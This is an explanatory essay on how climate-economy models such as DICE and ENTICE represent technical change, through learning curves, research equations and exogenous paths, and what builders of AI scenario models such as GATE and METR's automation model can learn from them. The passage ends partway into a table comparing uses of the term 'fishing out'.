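# Endogenous Technical Change in Climate-Economy Models: Lessons for Building AI Scenario Models

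## How climate-economy models and AI scenario models represent technology

Climate-economy models represent how the world economy and the climate affect each other. They are a type of integrated assessment model (IAM), a term for any model that couples an economy to another system in this way. Governments use climate IAMs to estimate the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and researchers use them to estimate the cost of limiting warming. Because the models run over a century or more, their results depend heavily on how fast clean technology gets cheaper. In the past few years, several groups have built similar models with AI development in place of the climate. Builders of both kinds of model have to decide what makes a technology improve and how much of that process to include in the model.

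### From output to damages in DICE

The most widely used climate IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which grew out of William Nordhaus's work around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version. Capital, labour and productivity determine world output, and each dollar of output produces some amount of emissions. Society can avoid a fraction of those emissions, and the rest builds up in the atmosphere and raises the temperature. Warming causes damage that grows with the square of the temperature rise. The damage is about 3.1% of world output at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. It reduces output, which leaves less to consume or invest and lowers emissions.

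Avoiding emissions also costs money. Economists call this the abatement cost, and in DICE its share of output follows a simple formula:

abatement cost share = θ₁ × μ^θ₂

Here μ is the fraction of emissions avoided, and θ₁ is the share of output needed to avoid all of them. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023), the longer working paper behind the article, puts θ₁ at about 11% of output in 2020 and θ₂ at 2.6. With those values, halving emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, against 11% for eliminating them. Because the last tonnes cost the most to avoid, modellers pay close attention to the marginal abatement cost, the cost of avoiding one more tonne.

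At μ = 1 the marginal cost equals the price of what Nordhaus calls a backstop technology, a zero-carbon source (perhaps solar or safe nuclear power) that can replace all fossil fuels at a high enough price. Barrage and Nordhaus set that price at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050. It falls by 1% a year until then and by 0.1% a year afterwards. Emissions per dollar of output also fall on their own, at first by 1.5% a year. Together the two trends cut the cost of a zero-emission economy from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% in 2100. Nothing that happens inside DICE can change either trend, so the backstop price in 2050 would be the same even if every coal plant closed by 2030.

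Modellers can use a climate-economy model for cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. Cost-benefit analysis finds the path of emission cuts that best balances the cost of abatement against the damage it prevents, so the amount of warming is a result of the analysis. Cost-effectiveness analysis finds the cheapest way to meet a climate target fixed in advance, such as 2 °C, and doesn't require a price on damage. The same assumption about technology can affect the two results differently. Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2025), in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, solved a small model both ways. When abatement gets cheaper by itself, the best policy is to cut less now and more later. Under cost-benefit analysis, the world then ends up cooler than it would without the improvement. Under a fixed target, the final temperature is the same, but the world reaches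 it sooner.

### Where the improvement comes from

Löschel's *Technological Change in Economic Models of Environmental Policy* defines technical change as an increase in output without an increase in inputs. Technical change is exogenous when it follows a path the modeller sets in advance, as the backstop price does in DICE. It is endogenous when it depends on quantities the model itself determines, such as spending on research or the number of solar panels in use.

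Whether technical change is exogenous or endogenous depends more on what a model includes than on the technology itself. Coppens and colleagues give the example of the lithium-ion battery, which phone makers improved for their own reasons, making electric car batteries cheaper. A climate model without a phone industry has to treat that gain as exogenous. But car batteries also need large capacity and high peak power, which improve faster when factories build many electric cars, and a climate model can represent that process. Most real technologies involve a similar mix of exogenous and endogenous change.

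Models represent endogenous technical change in two main ways. In models of research, a technology improves because someone funds the people, laboratories and equipment to improve it. Nuclear fusion is a clear example, since there is no fusion industry yet to learn from. In models of learning from deployment, often called learning-by-doing, a technology gets cheaper because firms make and install more of it. Coppens and colleagues think solar cells would still be expensive today if nobody had deployed them at large scale.

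Learning from deployment has a standard formula, the learning curve, also known as Wright's law:

cost = c₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

X is cumulative production, the total made so far, and c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was X₀. The exponent b is the learning elasticity. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by the same percentage each time. This percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate.

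At a learning rate of 20% (b of about 0.32), a product costs 80% of what it did after one doubling of cumulative production, 64% after two, and about 11% after ten. Ten doublings mean a roughly thousandfold increase in cumulative production, which takes about 26 years if that total grows by 30% a year. If yearly output stays constant, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so costs soon fall very slowly. Small errors in the learning rate also matter. At 15%, the cost after ten doublings is about 20% of the original, nearly twice as high as at 20%.

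### How modellers argued over technology

The debate over how models should represent technology predates climate policy. In 1972 a team at MIT led by Dennis Meadows published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of population, capital, food, pollution and resources to warn that unchecked growth would end in collapse. Cassen and Cointe (2022) recount in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* that the team deliberately left out technologies that were not yet feasible, because it did not want to rely on inventions nobody had made. Nordhaus and a group at the University of Sussex separately criticised the model, and both found that small changes to the rate of technical progress altered its behaviour, sometimes enough to prevent the collapse. The energy scenarios that IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, published in 1981 drew a similar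 criticism because their results mostly reproduced their input assumptions. Bill Keepin, who had worked there, found that the predicted shift to fast-breeder nuclear reactors depended on an unexplained assumption that their cost would drop sharply around 2000.

In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued in *Nature* for postponing most emission cuts and spending on research first, partly because new technology would make the cuts cheaper. One of the models behind the paper assumed that technology would improve at the same pace regardless of efforts to cut emissions. The energy economist Michael Grubb objected that technical change was not "manna from heaven", because markets and policies bring it about, so waiting could delay the improvement that was supposed to justify the wait. Nearly thirty years later, Coppens and colleagues found that, with a fixed climate target, learning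 from deployment weakens the case for delay but does not remove it. Modellers put a lot of work into research equations and learning curves in the years after the 1996 paper, but Coppens and colleagues find that technical change is still exogenous in most of the major models.

### AI scenario models

An AI scenario model projects how capable AI systems will become, and often how they will affect research or the economy. Its basic input is compute, the amount of calculation that chips can perform, measured in floating-point operations. Compute alone is a poor guide to capability because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Software efficiency measures how much less compute is needed for the same performance than at some starting date. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a developer triples its compute while better algorithms halve the compute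 needed, its effective compute rises sixfold.

*GATE* (2025), an IAM for AI from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this definition of effective compute. It also separates software from hardware, because a better algorithm raises the value of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only the chips that firms buy afterwards. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" only for the compute that runs automated researchers, excluding the compute that trains new models, so figures from the two works are not comparable.

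More effective compute raises the automated share, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI systems can do. (GATE applies the same idea to all tasks in the economy.) Estimates of this share depend on how it is defined. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Yet the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts from an assumed share of 25% to 50% in January 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a looser measure based on how much AI speeds up the work of researchers who still take part in it. It therefore helps to check which definition a model uses before interpreting its automated share.

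With only eight parameters, METR's model is small enough to show the loop that makes AI different:

1. Compute times software efficiency gives effective compute. METR's starting assumptions have software efficiency rising fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute rises thirteenfold.
2. More effective compute raises the automated share along an S-shaped curve. Going from 50% to 73% takes an increase in effective compute of somewhere between 4.5-fold and 67-fold, depending on a parameter that METR calls an educated guess. At thirteenfold a year, that is between seven and twenty months.
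3. Human researchers move to the tasks that remain. With half the tasks automated, twice as many people work on each remaining one, and with 90% automated, ten times as many.
4. The extra research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the process starts again.

Progress also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on which effect is stronger. Chan and colleagues list other factors that slow progress, including tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that take months no matter how skilled the researchers are.

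AI forecasting has repeated, in shorter form, the history of climate-economy modelling. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how its methods developed. Early forecasters estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra added an estimate of software progress. Tom Davidson's later model, and GATE after it, made that progress depend on research and let AI do part of the research. The equation they used for this came from growth economics, where climate modellers had also looked for theirs.

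In GATE, the dollar cost of a unit of effective compute falls as hardware and software improve, much as the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide falls in a climate-economy model. In both cases, the modeller has to decide what drives the fall. METR's model takes the growth of compute and the human workforce as given and includes only software and automation in its feedback loop, whereas in GATE the growing economy pays for more chips and more research. Like DICE, GATE solves for the investment path that maximises the value of consumption over time, while METR's model runs forward without optimising anything.

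The main difference between AI and technologies such as solar panels is that AI can contribute to research on itself, so a mistaken assumption about research feeds into every later step. METR noted that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each gain in capability comes more easily than the last, could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. *Limits to Growth* raised the same problem, but with AI there is much less time to find out who was right. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who build the AI Futures Model, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had put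 the probability of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, which hold only if the model's assumptions do, and that users should trust its exact numbers much less than its broad patterns. The same cautions apply to DICE. Anyone building or judging an AI scenario model will therefore spend most of their effort on the assumptions: what to leave out of the model, how research and deployment turn into progress, who pays for them, where the numbers come from, and what can be learned about the result from past data.

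## Choosing which technologies to leave exogenous

A modeller who leaves a technology exogenous still has to give it a path, and the form of that path affects the results. Climate modellers have mostly specified it in three ways: abatement costs that fall over time, energy or carbon efficiency that improves by itself, and a backstop technology that can replace fossil fuels at a set price. DICE combines all three.

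### The three devices as equations

Coppens and colleagues write the marginal abatement cost in a small DICE-type model as

marginal abatement cost = φ(t) × μ / σ(t)

Here μ is again the fraction of emissions avoided, σ is emissions per dollar of output before any abatement, and φ sets how steeply the cost rises as society avoids more. Exogenous progress in abatement means that φ falls along a curve fixed in advance:

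φ(t) = φ∞ + (φ₀ − φ∞) × e^(−gt)

The slope φ starts at φ₀ and approaches a long-run value φ∞ at a speed set by g. When Coppens and colleagues fitted this curve to 739 scenarios from 13 families of climate models, φ fell by about 3% a year towards a value about 85% below φ₀.

Autonomous efficiency improvement acts on σ instead. Emissions are

emissions = σ(t) × output × (1 − μ)

and the modeller lowers σ every year. Models with a separate energy sector often get a similar effect by shrinking the price of energy by a factor e^(−γt), as though each litre of fuel did slightly more work every year. Löschel describes the efficiency parameter as a rough measure of every improvement that prices do not cause. It therefore covers better machines as well as an economy's shift from heavy industry to services.

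A backstop, in Löschel's account, is an energy source that engineers already know but nobody yet sells commercially. Modellers usually assume that it is available in unlimited amounts at a constant, high cost. In DICE the last tonne avoided costs exactly the backstop price p, which fixes θ₁, the share of output needed to avoid all emissions:

θ₁(t) = p(t) × σ(t) / θ₂

In 2020, for example, the backstop price is about $696 a tonne (the 2050 price of $515, raised by 1% for each earlier year), and the economy emits about 0.41 tonnes per $1,000 of output. Multiplying the two and dividing by θ₂ = 2.6 gives 10.9% of output.

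### What each device does to the answer

In DICE, the cost of abating the last tonne of emissions falls 26% between 2020 and 2050, whatever happens in the meantime. The model has perfect foresight, as *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* points out, so its planner knows this in 2020 and has a reason to wait. The only benefit of acting early is the warming it prevents.

Under cost-benefit analysis, technical change still leaves the world cooler, because the best policy avoids every tonne of emissions that would do more damage than it costs to avoid. If the last tonne gets cheaper to avoid, avoiding it becomes worthwhile at a lower level of damage, and so at a lower temperature. In the simulations by Coppens and colleagues, technical change lowered warming in 2100 by at least 0.5 °C.

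The effect of autonomous efficiency is more complicated because it can lower or raise the marginal cost of abatement, depending on how strict the policy is. Suppose an economy would emit 100 units without abatement, and policy limits it to 80. If σ falls by 10%, emissions without abatement drop to 90, so the required cut shrinks from 20% to 11% and the marginal cost falls by almost 40%. If policy instead limits emissions to 20 units, the same fall in σ shrinks the required cut only from 80% to 78%. Each percentage point now removes fewer tonnes because emissions without abatement are lower, so the marginal cost rises by 8%.

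The turning point is at half of business as usual. Writing P for emissions and Y for output, μ equals 1 − P/(σY). Substituting this into the marginal cost and differentiating with respect to σ gives

(φ/σ²) × (2P/(σY) − 1)

This is positive when P is more than half of business-as-usual emissions, σY. In that range a fall in σ lowers the marginal cost, and when P is less than half of σY it raises the cost. Autonomous efficiency therefore makes the early part of the transition cheaper and the late part more expensive. Under cost-benefit analysis it leads to a higher peak temperature, while falling abatement costs lead to a lower one, although both trends count as technical progress.

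The late increase depends on what the modeller holds fixed. In the formula used by Coppens and colleagues, φ stays the same while σ falls, so the last tonne, which costs φ/σ, gets more expensive. DICE sets the price of the last tonne directly. Substituting θ₁ into its marginal cost cancels σ and leaves p × μ^1.6, so a cleaner economy does not pay more for its last tonne. Two models with identical efficiency trends can therefore give different costs for the end of the transition.

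With a backstop, avoiding a tonne of emissions never costs more than p, however strict the policy, and a carbon tax at that level eliminates emissions. Löschel notes that backstops often supply a large share of the world's energy by mid-century in long-run projections, so their assumed price and arrival date largely determine the result. He also warns that models which let a new technology take over at once leave out the cost and delay of replacing old equipment, and so underestimate the cost of climate policy.

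### Why most models keep technology exogenous

Coppens and colleagues surveyed the models that researchers use for climate policy. They began with 87 and kept those that covered the whole world, had appeared in a publication in the previous three years, estimated the cost of cutting emissions from energy, and had been used in several papers or projects. After merging versions of the same model, they had 22 model families.

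| Treatment of technology | Families | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | 13 | DICE, GCAM, MESSAGE |
| Unanticipated learning | 5 | IMACLIM-R, POLES, E3ME |
| Fully endogenous | 4 | IMAGE, MARKAL/TIMES, REMIND, WITCH |

With unanticipated learning, deployment lowers later costs, but the model's deployment decisions don't account for this benefit. The survey's term for this is "semi-endogenous", which growth economists use for something else. Only two of the 22 models, E3ME and WITCH, represent research spending explicitly. An earlier review, from 2008, found research in a larger share of models, but most of those were one-off projects.

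The solution method explains only part of this pattern. To count later savings as a benefit of early deployment, a model has to choose its whole path at once. Only eight of the 22 families can do that, while the others solve one period at a time. Yet four of those eight, including DICE, keep technology exogenous.

Computation is another reason to leave a technology exogenous. *Modeling myths* (Grubb, Wieners and Yang, 2021) describes how modellers at Grubb's institute added learning from deployment to TIAM, a large energy model, for a 2013 study. The new version took so much computing, and was so unstable and hard to supply with input values, that nobody has used it since. With learning, several different paths can each look cheaper than slight variations on them, and the software may settle on one that isn't the cheapest overall. Most of the model runs in the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental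 Panel on Climate Change left out induced innovation, even though several of the models could represent it.

Modellers also lack data to separate the possible causes of falling costs. In the scenarios that Coppens and colleagues used, cumulative abatement rises steadily with time, so they could attribute the fall in costs to either time or abatement but could not estimate how much each contributed.

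### The case against DICE, and the defence

In DICE's cost formula, cutting emissions by half in 2040 costs the same whether the world cut them by 45% the year before or did nothing. Grubb and colleagues call this assumption "temporal independence" and argue that it leaves out three features of real energy systems:

- **Inertia.** Power stations last for decades, and major energy transitions typically take 20 to 40 years. Some have gone faster: coal's share of British electricity fell from 35% in 2013 to under 5% five years later.
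- **Induced innovation.** Across 30 studies, a 10% rise in energy prices increased energy patenting by 3% to 6%.
- **Path dependence.** Past choices shape later ones. Rich countries with similar incomes differ almost threefold in energy use per person, and the gap in their carbon emissions has not closed over the decades.

DICE-PACE, a variant of DICE built to measure how much this matters, treats part of the abatement cost as a one-time cost of changing the energy system. A parameter called pliability sets how large that part is. At a pliability of zero, the model is the same as DICE, and society pays for clean energy for as long as it uses it. At a pliability of one, society pays only for the change, after which clean energy costs no more than fossil fuel. Raising pliability from zero to one increased optimal initial spending on abatement from 0.055% of world output to about 0.3%. Warming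 stayed below 2.3 °C even with DICE's modest estimate of climate damage.

The fivefold figure is for the extreme case. Grubb and colleagues think real pliability lies between 0.5 and 1, but they offer this range as a suggestion for further research, not as a measurement.

Barrage and Nordhaus rank endogenous technical change among the most important market failures missing from DICE. They defend the omission by arguing that models exist to give insight into particular questions, and that a model must be small for researchers to run it many times to study uncertainty. DICE-2023 solves eleven 500-year scenarios in 12 seconds. Grubb and colleagues agree that larger models are hard to explain and are criticised as black boxes.

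That defence justifies a small model, but a model can be small without assuming temporal independence. DICE-PACE adds only a cost term and two parameters to DICE, and it is still small enough to run easily. A better reason for caution is that no one has measured pliability for the world economy. But leaving pliability out of DICE amounts to setting it to zero, and the evidence on energy prices and solar costs makes zero one of the least likely values.

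### What AI models set by hand

AI modellers make the same choice about different inputs. The comparison below covers GATE, the AI Futures Model, METR's small model and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Set in advance | Solved inside the model | Left out |
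|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | The list of tasks in the economy | Investment, chips, hardware and software research, automation, output | Productivity growth outside AI; data |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Growth of compute and staff | Automation of coding, quality of research decisions, software efficiency | AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy |
| METR's model | Growth of compute and staff | Automated share, software efficiency | AI's effect on hardware and investment |
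| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | The path of compute | Algorithmic progress, time horizon | AI speeding up its own software research without limit |

Leaving something out of a model is also an exogenous assumption. GATE omits productivity growth outside AI to keep the model simple and solvable, which has the same effect as setting that growth to zero. A straight-line forecast is the extreme case because it treats every cause of progress as exogenous. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute grew rapidly. Extending that trend doesn't account for a possible slowdown in compute growth.

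Setting an input by hand also means choosing which measurement to use. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. Each could reasonably be called "compute growth", but if sustained for three years, these rates would multiply the starting amount by about 18, 97 and 64, respectively.

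### A test for leaving a variable exogenous

A variable can stay exogenous only if no scenario or policy under study would change what drives it, so a variable that can be left exogenous in one study may have to be modeled endogenously in another.

DICE can leave population exogenous for most questions, since a carbon tax has little effect on birth rates. Energy efficiency needs to be endogenous when the policy is a carbon tax, because it responds to energy prices. Löschel describes a study of 1954 to 1994 by Dowlatabadi and Oravetz, who found that efficiency worsened by about 1.6% a year while energy prices were falling and improved by about 1% a year once they rose after 1974. A fixed trend fitted to the earlier period would have wrongly predicted that efficiency would keep worsening in the later one.

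For AI, the growth of human research staff can probably stay exogenous in a forecast that covers two or three years and assumes no change in policy. That assumption fails if the scenario includes a surge of investment or a limit on hiring. In a study of compute limits, compute is exogenous because the policy sets its path. But if AI systems earn money that pays for more chips, or help design them, compute depends on what happens in the scenario, and the model needs an equation for it.

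Software efficiency should be endogenous in almost every scenario worth studying. Researchers need compute to run experiments, so a compute limit also slows algorithmic progress. The forecast under compute slowdowns therefore derives algorithmic progress from experimental compute. It would have underestimated the delay if software had improved on a fixed schedule in the model.

When a variable shouldn't be left exogenous but there is no good evidence for an equation, the modeller can write a separate path for each scenario and state the reasoning behind it. A single path is not enough, even if it matches a richer model in one case. Coppens and colleagues show that an exogenous cost path can reproduce the best policy from a model of research almost exactly, as long as research is cheap relative to output. Under other policies the two models give different results, so the exogenous version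 can't be trusted to compare policies.

### How a wrong choice shows in the output

The easiest check is to run two scenarios that should lead to different technology and compare the results. If software efficiency in 2030 is the same with and without a ban on large training runs, the modeller has left out the ban's effect on software progress.

A model can also fit its calibration scenarios well when the choice is wrong. Coppens and colleagues calibrated two versions of their model to the same set of scenarios, one with exogenous progress and one with learning from deployment. The optimal initial marginal abatement cost under cost-benefit analysis differed by $73 a tonne, almost entirely because the version with learning justified a subsidy for early deployment. A model that leaves out the learning benefit of early deployment treats early action as purely a cost, which makes delay look sensible.

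A large manual correction to a model's output also suggests that the model leaves out a link that matters for the question. The AI Futures Model gave a 43% probability that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated coding. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, raised this to 60%, in large part because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

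One revision to a forecast may just correct a bad number, but repeated revisions in the same direction usually mean that something the modeller fixed in advance is responding to events. Tom Davidson's model of AI automation originally put artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and AI Futures Project reports that with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Successive versions of DICE cut the projected cost of avoiding ten billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 by two-thirds, before the 2016 version raised it again.

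An exogenous path can become inconsistent with the rest of the model. AI Futures Project calculated that if the revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion in late 2025, kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A modeller who sets compute growth by hand should check how much the chips would cost each year and whether anyone in the scenario could pay for them.

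## Writing an equation for progress through R and D

When a technology can't stay exogenous because research drives it, the model needs an equation that turns research into progress. Sue Wing (2006), in *Representing induced technological change in models for climate policy analysis*, breaks the task into steps. The modeller picks the variables that count as inputs and outputs of innovation, decides how one becomes the other, and then writes that as a function with numbers in it. Climate modellers have made these choices differently, and their equations look less alike than they are. Growth economics offers a form that covers nearly all of them, and *GATE* uses it for both hardware and software:

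growth rate of A = κ × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology, such as software efficiency or the amount of clean energy that a dollar buys. R is research effort, which can mean money, people or compute, and κ is a constant that sets the scale. The returns exponent λ is the percentage rise in A's growth rate when effort rises by 1%. At λ = 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the growth rate, because teams duplicate each other's work (economists call this "stepping on toes"). The difficulty exponent β is the percentage fall in the growth rate when A rises by 1% and effort stays the same. At β = 1, doubling A halves its growth rate at the same effort.

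### Growing effort and frozen effort

Suppose effort grows at a steady rate n, and call the technology's growth rate g. Rising effort pushes g up at the rate λn, while the rising level of the technology pulls it down at the rate βg, so

growth rate of g = λn − βg

When g is small, the right-hand side is positive and progress speeds up. When g is large, progress slows down. It settles where the two terms cancel:

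g = λn / β

With λ = 0.6, β = 1 and research effort growing by 5% a year, the technology's growth rate settles at 3% a year. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because a constant rate of progress requires ever-growing effort. A one-off increase in the research budget does not change this long-run rate. Doubling the budget would immediately raise growth from 3% to about 4.5%, but growth would then drift back to 3%. The technology would end up 2^(λ/β) times as good as it would otherwise have been, or about 52% better.

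Now freeze effort, so that n = 0. The growth rate then changes by −βg² a year. This is easier to follow through its inverse, 1/g, which simply rises by β every year. Turning it back over gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

With β = 1 and a starting rate of 10%, 1/g rises from 10 to 20 over ten years, so growth halves to 5%. The next halving takes another twenty years. Growth slows much sooner in technologies that are improving faster. METR's starting assumption that software efficiency rises fivefold a year is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of about 161%. If β were 1 and research effort stayed constant, that rate would halve in seven and a half months, and software efficiency would then be rising only 2.2-fold a year.

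If β is zero, constant research effort produces the same percentage improvement every year, and any permanent increase in effort permanently raises the growth rate. If β is negative, each advance makes the next percentage gain easier. Even with constant effort, growth then becomes infinite after 1/(|β| × g₀) years, where g₀ is the starting growth rate. For β = −0.5 and g₀ = 10%, that takes twenty years. When AI does the research, R rises along with A, so the outcome depends on more than the sign of β.

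The value of β also depends on how the modeller measures the technology. Suppose one modeller tracks a stock of knowledge, and another tracks productivity, which rises with the square root of that stock. Productivity then grows half as fast as knowledge, and its β is twice as large. Both equations can describe the same history, but a β estimated for knowledge would be wrong in an equation for cost.

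### Four climate models in the same form

Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai's model of 2000 follows a firm that has to meet an emissions target as cheaply as possible. The firm can cut emissions, at a cost that falls as its stock of knowledge H rises, or it can spend an amount I on research to raise H:

change in H = α × H + k × Ψ(I, H)

The term α × H is exogenous progress at a fixed rate. Setting k to zero removes the effect of research, so the same equation covers models with and without it. Ψ is a general function, so the equation alone does not specify how difficult research is. If the modeller chooses Ψ = I^λ × H^(1−β) and divides by H, the result is the research law plus the constant α. Because of this constant, when research input is held constant, the growth rate of knowledge decays towards α instead of zero.

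Nordhaus, in *Modeling Induced Innovation in Climate-Change Policy*, gave two reasons why most studies had avoided the subject. Economists had no firm evidence on what determines technical change, and research involves externalities and increasing returns, which are hard to model. He suspected that leaving it out made emission cuts look too expensive. His own attempt was a version of DICE called R&DICE. Nordhaus, in *Induced Technological Change with Applications to Modeling of Climate-Change Policies*, describes how it drew on David Popp's doctoral research into the effect of energy prices on invention. Apart from a constant term, R&DICE makes emissions per dollar of output fall at the rate

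ψ₁ × R^ψ₂

where R is spending on energy research. Because ψ₂ is below 1, piling more research into a single year brings diminishing returns. The level of the technology doesn't appear, though, so β is zero. In effect the supply of ideas refills every year, and a constant research budget cuts emissions per dollar by the same percentage indefinitely.

Popp then built his own model, ENTICE (2004), also on top of DICE. New energy knowledge in ENTICE is

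a × R^b × H^φ

with both b and φ between 0 and 1. Dividing by H gives a growth rate of a × R^b / H^(1−φ), so λ is b, and β is 1 − φ, somewhere between 0 and 1. Knowledge therefore grows semi-endogenously, and a frozen budget leads to slower and slower progress. ENTICE also separates knowledge from its effect on emissions. Knowledge acts as a partial substitute for fossil fuel in supplying energy, which brings in diminishing returns a second time. The model has a cost for drawing researchers away from other work, too. But Coppens and colleagues point out that research in ENTICE improves only the clean side, while dirty technology follows an exogenous path.

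Directed technical change removes that restriction. Research can improve either clean or dirty technology, and researchers choose between them according to which pays better. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous brought this approach into the mainstream of climate economics in 2012. Each technology in their model follows the equation

growth rate of A = ξ × z

where z is the number of scientists working on it and ξ is a constant. In terms of the research law, λ is 1 and β is 0. The total number of scientists is fixed, so each one who moves to clean energy leaves dirty energy.

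### Why a temporary subsidy allows a low carbon tax

Dirty energy starts with a large lead in the Acemoglu model. Scientists who want profits work on it because a 1% improvement is worth more in the technology that most people already use. Sue Wing uses the phrase "ineffectual innovation" for an improvement to a technique that stays too expensive for anyone to adopt, and early clean research has much the same problem.

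A carbon tax could redirect the scientists, but only by making energy expensive in the meantime. A research subsidy redirects them without raising energy prices. Since β is zero, clean technology then improves by a constant percentage every year. Once it has overtaken dirty technology, clean research is more profitable and the government can end the subsidy. If clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, energy users switch as well. The carbon tax only has to cover the damage from emissions, and an extra tonne does less damage in a world that will soon stop emitting, so the tax stays low permanently.

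The argument depends heavily on β, and learning curves provide evidence about β. To see this, let A be the inverse of unit cost. Wright's law then makes A proportional to X^b, where X is cumulative production. The growth rate of A is b times yearly production divided by X, and X is proportional to A^(1/b). Putting these together gives

growth rate of A = constant × yearly production / A^(1/b)

This is the research law with yearly production in place of research effort, λ equal to 1 and β equal to 1/b. A learning rate of 20% implies a β of about 3.1. Coppens and colleagues quote learning rates of 32% for solar cells and 42% for batteries, which imply β values of about 1.8 and 1.3. Any learning rate below 50% implies a β above 1, far from Acemoglu's value of zero.

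When β is zero, each extra unit of research cuts cost by the same percentage, whereas on a learning curve each doubling of the cumulative total does. Suppose the first ten units of research halve the cost of clean energy. In the Acemoglu model, the next ten halve it again, so doubling the cumulative total from 10 to 20 units cuts the cost by 50%, doubling it from 20 to 40 cuts it by 75%, and from 40 to 80 by 94%. A learning curve would give 50% each time. Coppens and colleagues therefore conclude that such models cannot reproduce learning curves.

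The Acemoglu model would appear to reproduce learning curves in one case. If cost falls by a steady percentage every year and cumulative production also grows by a steady percentage, a plot of one against the other looks exactly like a learning curve, whatever caused the fall in cost. The resemblance ends when the growth rate of production changes.

A more realistic β changes the policy result a great deal. Suppose clean technology starts out one-third as productive as dirty technology, and moving all the scientists to it improves it at an initial rate of 4% a year. With β = 0, it catches up in about 27 years. With β = 3 and the same number of scientists, it takes about 217 years, so the subsidy would not be temporary in practice. More scientists or a deployment programme would shorten the wait but raise the cost, and the case for a low tax relied on the subsidy being cheap.

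Later models of directed technical change weaken Acemoglu's assumption without abandoning it. In Stephie Fried's 2018 model, a sector also benefits from knowledge in the other sector. Its growth rate is

ξ × z^ι × [A / (A + A′)]^(−ς)

where A′ is the other sector's technology, and ι and ς lie between 0 and 1. As clean technology pulls ahead, it has less to borrow and its growth slows. When the two sectors are level, β works out at half of ς, so it is below 0.5, and it shrinks further as the lead grows. That is still too small to give a learning curve.

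### Separating knowledge from productivity

Coppens and colleagues trace the optimistic assumption to patent data, which suggest that existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to produce. Learning curves, however, suggest that progress gets harder. Both can be true if each new patent adds less to productivity than the one before.

Rob Hart's 2019 model works this way by giving knowledge and productivity separate equations. Knowledge H grows through research, builds on existing knowledge in both sectors, and slowly decays. Productivity depends on knowledge through a curve that flattens out:

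A = Ā × H / (H* + H)

Ā is the highest productivity that physics allows, and H* is the amount of knowledge needed to get halfway there. Differentiating this gives

growth rate of A = (1 − A/Ā) × growth rate of H

When productivity is at 10% of its maximum, it grows 90% as fast as knowledge. At 90% of the maximum, it grows only 10% as fast, so researchers can keep adding to knowledge quickly while the cost of energy barely changes.

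If we leave out decay and the contribution of the other sector, β for productivity in Hart's model is (s + ς)/(1 − s), where s is A/Ā, the share of maximum productivity already reached, and ς is the difficulty exponent for knowledge itself. If ς is 0.2, β starts at 0.2, passes 1 when productivity reaches 40% of its maximum, and is 11 at 90%. So research behaves roughly as it does in the Acemoglu model early on, but later becomes much harder than on any ordinary learning curve.

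This fixes the worst problem, since a mature technology no longer improves at a constant rate for a constant effort. It does not fully match the evidence, because β is constant along a learning curve but keeps rising in Hart's model. The model also needs a value for Ā, which can be derived from physics for many energy technologies. Nobody knows the value for AI software, so a modeller who uses Hart's equation for software has to guess the parameter that determines when progress slows.

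### The two meanings of "fishing out"

Writers on technical change often use two metaphors for how existing knowledge affects new progress. Researchers are "standing on the shoulders of giants" when existing knowledge makes progress easier, and "fishing out" the pond when it makes progress harder. Neither metaphor makes clear whether progress means an absolute gain or a percentage gain.

Multiplying the research law by A gives the absolute gain:

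change in A = κ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Coppens and colleagues use "fishing out" to mean that this absolute gain shrinks as A rises, which happens only when β is above 1. *GATE* uses the term to mean that the growth rate shrinks as A rises, which happens whenever β is above 0. The two works therefore give the same equation opposite labels when β is between 0 and 1.

| Equation | β | Label in Coppens and colleagues | Label in GATE |
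|---|---|---|---|
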